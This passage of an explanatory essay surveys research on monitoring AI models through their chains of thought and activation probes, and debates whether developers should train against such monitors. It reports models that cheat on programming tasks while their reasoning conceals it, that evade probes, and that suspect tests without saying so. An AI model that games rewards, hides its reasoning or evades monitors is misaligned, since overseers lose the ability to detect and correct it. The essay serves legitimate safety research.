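Reasoning may become less informative even if no developer repeats these mistakes. In March 2026, OpenAI said that models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought and called this limitation reassuring for safety. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. Models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through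 their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested frontier models for the UK's AI Security Institute before the models were released. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning for being informative about the answer. For each prompt the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and answer $o_i$, and each pair earns

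$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}(o_i \mid x)}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the answer and $\bar{\pi}(o_i \mid x)$ is the answer's probability averaged over all $n$ pieces of reasoning. This estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, given the prompt. Say a model solves a programming problem honestly in one reply and cheats in another. If it writes the same bland reasoning before both, the reasoning doesn't help to predict the answer, and the reward is 0. If the reasoning announces the approach, so that each answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other, the logarithm is $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$.

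This involves no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. But the reward would be just as high if the model began its reasoning with "First" when it was about to cheat and "Firstly" when it wasn't. To discourage such codes, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when its answers after a piece of reasoning diverge from those the original model would give after the same text. The original model is no more likely to cheat after "First" than after "Firstly", so a model that used the words as a code would incur the penalty.

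They tested the method on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming problems without its reasoning giving it away.

| | Answers that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

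Undetected cheating fell from about 85 per cent of answers to about 17 per cent with the full method. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less rather than reasoning more openly. If it had still cheated 86.3 per cent of the time, the monitor's better detection rate would only have brought undetected cheating down to 54 per cent. Anwar and colleagues call the reduction in cheating "replacement" and the more open reasoning "revelation", and the reward is the same for either. The repair was partial, since the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheating. The method also helped monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

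### Which lessons carry over to activations?

The output-supervision result probably applies to probes too. A training signal can change a channel that isn't used to compute it, and Wong and colleagues saw something similar when their probe's scores drifted even though the algorithm never took gradients through the probe. Keeping a held-out probe out of the reward removes one source of pressure on it but doesn't guarantee that it will still work at the end of training.

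A grader could also receive a probe's score by mistake, as easily as it received the written reasoning. With a small change, Redwood's automated test would work here. It would alter the probe's score, leave the reply alone, and check whether the reward changes. The concern about rare events applies as well, because a probe's AUC over thousands of ordinary replies is little evidence of how well it detects a kind of lie that appears once in 100,000 replies.

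Written reasoning can permanently lose the information a monitor needs to detect a lie, but activations can't lose it in the same way. If a model writes exactly the same reasoning before a lie and before the truth, no monitor can tell the two apart from the reasoning, however much it is retrained. But the model computes its answer from its activations, so if it is about to give two different answers, the activations must differ somewhere, and there is a difference for a retrained probe to find. Activations can also show what the written reasoning left out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural tests, interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test, although its written reasoning didn't mention this.

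This guarantee means only that the activations contain what the model is about to say. They need not also contain, in any easily readable form, whether the model represents it as false. A retrained probe could therefore detect denials rather than lies, as Jayabahu's ally-only probes did. Training a better probe requires labelled lies, which are hardest to get when the written reasoning no longer reveals them.

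Because words have public meanings, Anthropic could also paraphrase a chain of thought and check that nothing important depended on the exact wording. A researcher couldn't paraphrase a vector of activations without already knowing what it means. A model that leaves a long plan out of its written reasoning may also become unable to carry the plan out, while one that moves a feature to a direction a probe doesn't measure may still work just as well. Any single probe could therefore be easier to evade than a reader of the reasoning, though evading every probe that someone might later fit should be much harder.

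## Should developers train on model internals?

Many AI safety researchers think developers shouldn't train against probes at all, though a developer who expects other probes to keep working may see little harm in training against one. The researchers' argument starts with a problem much older than language models.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gives a classic example in which people farm rats because someone is paying for rat tails to reduce the number of rats.

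A lie detector can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its reading is a reply's true dishonesty plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. If training favours replies with low readings, only part of the drop in the reading is a drop in dishonesty:

$$\text{expected drop in dishonesty} = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{drop in reading}$$

Here $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$ measure how widely dishonesty and error vary between replies. If they vary equally, half the improvement is real. Once training has removed the more blatant lies, dishonesty might vary only half as much as error, in which case a fifth of any further improvement is real.

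The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't give the proportions of these two effects, and much of the later dispute is about them.

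### The Most Forbidden Technique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the argument into a rule in March 2025, after OpenAI published its experiments with penalising models for bad intentions in their written reasoning. An AI produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study M with a technique T. Mowshowitz tells developers to train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to find out when a model is misbehaving.

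The rule covers more than gradients and rewards. Suppose a monitor reveals that a model cheats by exploiting a bug, and the developer fixes the bug and trains again. The monitor never penalizes the model, but each fix removes a kind of cheating it can detect and leaves the undetectable kinds in place. OpenAI raised this possibility, though it had found no evidence of it.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid most of what makes monitoring useful, since a developer who finds a problem will want to fix it. Mowshowitz seems to treat these indirect uses as a matter of degree, and advises developers to use such pressure "wisely", which is closer to limiting it than to banning it.

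### Losing the exam

People who cite the rule often don't distinguish between two objections, either of which can be true without the other. They may mean that the training won't make a model honest, or that it will ruin the test developers need to check whether the model is honest.

| | Another test still works | No test still works |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the model honest | Developers can confirm it | The model looks honest |
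| Training did not make it honest | Developers catch it | The model looks honest |

The right-hand column is why a ruined test matters even if the training usually succeeds.

Teachers face the same problem with exams. Practice questions help students learn, but if the teacher drills the class on the actual exam paper, a student who has memorised the answers gets the same mark as one who understands the subject. For this reason, machine-learning researchers keep a held-out test set, data that the model never trains on.

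Matt MacDermott has put numbers on the value of a held-out test, in an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises. Suppose only 10 per cent of training runs produce an aligned model, one that wants what its developers intended. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

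$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

If the developer trains on the test instead, and the test is easy to fool, every model passes and the chance stays at 10 per cent.

This argument depends almost entirely on the test being "easy to fool". Suppose the training fixes a share $q$ of the misaligned models and teaches the rest to fool the test. The chance that a model is aligned is then $0.1 + 0.9q$, which is above 50 per cent when $q$ is above about 44 per cent. The case for saving the test therefore depends on how well the training works, so the two objections are less separate than they look.

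A developer with two such tests has more options. In this table, the tests make independent mistakes, and training on one or both fixes 30 per cent of misaligned models:

| How the developer uses the tests | Chance that an accepted model is aligned | Training runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|
| Both held out | 90% | 11 |
| One in training, one held out | 84% | 2.5 |
| Both in training | 37% | 1 |

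Holding out both tests gives the safest model, but few developers could afford the eleven frontier training runs it takes. Using one test in training is almost as safe and far cheaper. Training on both might fix more than 30 per cent, since two tests are harder to fool than one, but it would have to fix about 82 per cent to match the middle row.

### Nanda's case for experiments

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, replied to the critics in February 2026 with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that every training signal is a stand-in for what the developer wants, including people's ratings of a model's answers, and that training on those ratings can also teach a model to look good. He therefore sees no reason in principle to allow this pressure on behaviour but forbid it on internals.

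John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Wentworth also objects to training on people's ratings, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. His position is consistent, but it rules out the main methods developers now use to make models helpful and harmless.

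Nanda also thinks researchers could learn things from a model's internals that they can't learn from its behaviour, such as whether it did the right thing for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. Friedl and colleagues' proof supports looking beyond behaviour, but it doesn't show that researchers can learn such things with any existing probe.

The test may also not be good enough yet to be worth protecting. Nanda doesn't trust any current lie detector, and regards the interpretability results in system cards (the reports companies publish with new models) as experimental and not seriously relied on. This may be changing, since Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Even a mediocre test has value. In MacDermott's example, a test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time raises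 the chance of an aligned model from 10 to 50 per cent.

In a comment under Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen argues that training on internals, unlike training on behaviour, leaves developers with nothing further to examine. Developers who train on behaviour can still read the chain of thought, and those who train on the chain of thought can still examine the activations. Schoen also expects companies to get the burden of proof backwards by assuming that a useful technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise.

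Nanda answers that "model internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) may still work. Nanda also expects that outside researchers could easily show that a technique hides misbehaviour, though it would be harder to show that the tools it breaks were important.

Schoen's argument is strong against a developer who trains on their only good detector, but much weaker if the developer has several detectors that fail in different cases. Nobody has yet shown that any developer has such a set of detectors.

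Nanda argues for doing the research now partly on the grounds that companies won't rush to use the results, because changing frontier training software is a nuisance. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", but expected regular retraining of the probe to be much harder. Someone replied that the work would take a few days at most, and didn't see retraining as a big obstacle either. Someone in the same discussion also pointed out that many reward models are already linear probes on a network's last layer, apparently without harm to interpretability. But the input to such a probe is the reward model's own activations as it processes the other model's text, so the setup is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the model in training.

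### Frozen probes, retrained probes and opposite guesses

Nanda worries more about a probe that developers keep retraining, say every 100 steps, than about a frozen one. If a model learns to evade a frozen probe, researchers can probably train a new one that works, but a model that learns to evade each new probe may develop representations that no probe can read. Unfortunately, Nanda adds, retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

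In response to this argument, one commenter pointed out that a model's having moved a feature from one linear direction to another doesn't suggest that it will next make the feature undetectable to all linear probes. It will probably move the feature to another linear direction, where a retrained probe will find it again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

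The experiments so far support the commenter's view. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, retrained probes improved the models' behaviour where frozen ones had failed, and fresh probes still worked about as well as before. But the models were fairly small, and Nanda's concern is about longer training.

Commenters and Nanda also made opposite guesses about whether training is safer when no gradient passes through the probe. Nanda is less concerned when a probe's score enters only the reward. A commenter thinks this is worse, because a gradient through one probe will mostly disable that probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the model to avoid setting off probes in general. Wong and colleagues found that scores can fall without any gradient through the probe, so using the score only in the reward isn't harmless. Settling the disagreement would require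 training the same model both ways until it improved by the same amount, then comparing the two results on a wide range of held-out probes.

The purpose of the training may also matter. Nanda guesses that using internals to teach a model a tidier coding style, or the customs of a user's country, would do little damage to lie detectors. Training against deception may be riskier because it puts pressure on exactly the representations that auditors need.

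### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, has built a research programme on this technique. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes it in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers today train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again, which McGrath compares to a lottery ticket. Goodfire wants to see what a model would learn from each example and then choose what it does learn.

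In McGrath's illustration, a model trains on text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. It gets better at mathematics, but it also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature $k$ it computes

$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{k,t}\,\big(v_k^\top g_t\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $z_{k,t}$ is the feature's value at token $t$, $v_k$ is its direction in the activations and $g_t$ is the gradient there. A large $a_k$ means that this example pushes hard on that feature. Each feature has a label in ordinary language, so a developer could ask for the mathematics without the pirate talk. In the longer run, a language model with a written set of principles could make these choices for every example.

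The measure misses any feature that is inactive in the text, even if the update would switch it on, because $z_{k,t}$ is then 0 and so is $a_k$. McGrath calls the method early and "somewhat hacky", and expects to need much better tools.

McGrath agrees that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns the trait another way, as Grant and colleagues found with "evil". Goodfire's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", which means changing what the model learns without blocking what it must learn to fit the data. The essay reports that Goodfire has algorithms that do this, but doesn't describe how they work. Its main evidence is the hallucination work, where the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

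McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, so that the tests stay valid. This split is practical because training tools have to run constantly on little compute, while a test before release can be slow and use more. McGrath admits that the two sets may not be independent enough. The most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how networks represent features, so both sets could fail on a model that broke it. McGrath also calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants them tested extensively before anyone uses them near a frontier model.

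### Money and unexplained components

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. On the day the essay appeared, the company announced it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic asked where its profits would come from, if not from helping the leading AI companies train their models.

McGrath replied that those companies would make terrible customers, since there are few of them and they could easily develop the techniques themselves. McGrath would endorse the technique for frontier training only with a strong way to separate training from testing, but declined to promise that Goodfire would never sell to leading AI companies, because it might want to offer them monitoring tools or a training method that had met this standard. The critic welcomed the answers but still thought Goodfire poorly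 placed to judge the risks, partly because it had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. McGrath said Goodfire's standard paperwork no longer included these agreements.

Satya Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether choosing among parts of a gradient differs from penalising bad thoughts. The main technical objection, made in one reply, was that the two would differ only if developers could correctly interpret every part. Since they can't, the pressure moves into the parts nobody understands.

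This happened in *BLOCK-EM*. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features linked to misalignment, and with longer training the misalignment returned through other features. But partial understanding can still be useful. The same penalty worked well for one pass through the data, and training creates no pressure to move a trait into unexplained features if the model can fit the data without it. The pirate example is encouraging because the accent doesn't affect the answers to the sums. It is less clear that a model rewarded for persuading people can do equally well without deceiving them.

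Byrnes, also replying to Benson, thinks there is probably a good theory of how to use interpretability in training, but expects it to look quite different from Goodfire's work.

### Under what conditions?

By 2026 many participants had moved from "never" to "only if", though they disagreed about what should follow the "if".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that developers should keep some measure of alignment for checking, and never train on it or on anything remotely similar. It is hard to know what counts as similar. Two detectors may share blind spots, or training against one may make the other less reliable. In the earlier example, using one test in training and holding out another gave an 84 per cent chance of an aligned model. If every model that fools the first test also fools the second, the chance drops to about 35 per cent.

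A held-out test can also fail without any such pressure. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments with probes and language-model monitors, and recommends that developers have a specific reason, from theory or experiment, to believe a held-out test will still work after training. There is no established method for showing this yet. Some critics conclude that training on internals should wait, because nobody can currently assemble enough unrelated monitors.

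**One proposal is to train on internals last and keep the earlier version.** A developer would finish all training for ability, train on internals once, and then stop. It would run its safety evaluations on the version from before that last step and publish both versions. The reasoning comes from natural selection. If penalties for detectable misbehaviour alternate with training that creates new misbehaviour, the kinds that escape detection accumulate over many rounds.

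Testing the earlier version would certainly provide a useful comparison, but it only shows whether there was a problem to fix. Users of the later version need to know whether the training fixed it. The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it sounds, because evasion can build up over the thousands of small updates that one round of training can contain.

**Training signals should be harder to change than the behaviour.** A linear probe reads one direction in the activations, and a model can often change that direction without changing its plans. A signal tied to something the model needs in order to think would be harder to escape. Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions may offer such signals, since it holds that very different minds will converge on the same simple summaries of the world. A detector for one of those summaries might be difficult to evade without making the model worse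 at its work. However, Wentworth wants to use this understanding to write goals directly into a model, not to train against detectors.

Combining several weaker signals might have the same effect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could use its reasoning to get past either of two monitors but not both. But a developer who trains on every available monitor has none left to check whether this worked.

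**Developers should avoid rewards that conflict.** *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, classifies rewards for written reasoning by how they relate to the reward for the answer. If a task rewards cheating while a monitor penalises any mention of it, the two conflict, and training made the reasoning less informative in such cases. A reward for readable reasoning rarely conflicts with the reward for the answer. The same classification might work for activations. Developers could apply it before training starts, which is an advantage over Nanda's comparison of how hard evasion and honesty are to learn.

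When a monitor flags a reply, a developer could describe what went wrong, turn the description into a general principle, and teach the model to reason with that principle instead of penalising the reply. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* predicts that this would produce less hidden misbehaviour than a penalty would. That seems plausible, since the model learns from an example of what to do and not just from a number, but the proposal hasn't been tested directly.

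### Current practice

The largest developers report keeping most of these signals out of training. Anthropic has made the clearest statement about internals, saying that it doesn't train Claude against activation monitors. For written reasoning, OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment and a thread by Sam Bowman of Anthropic both state that the judge scoring a model's answers doesn't see its chain of thought. Both companies have broken this separation by accident, however. Nanda would be very surprised if developers used internals in frontier training in the near future.

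Some companies already use signals from a model's internals without training on them. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast, the Japanese company Rakuten uses Goodfire's methods to detect personal data in text before it reaches outside providers. The detector reads the internals of a model that has finished training, so the model cannot adapt to it.

Goodfire has since announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, with a reproduction of its *Features as Rewards* method. Nanda had guessed that the natural customers for such techniques were companies that fine-tune open models, because they are more numerous and have less expertise. Those companies are also the least likely to build a second set of detectors and leave it out of training.
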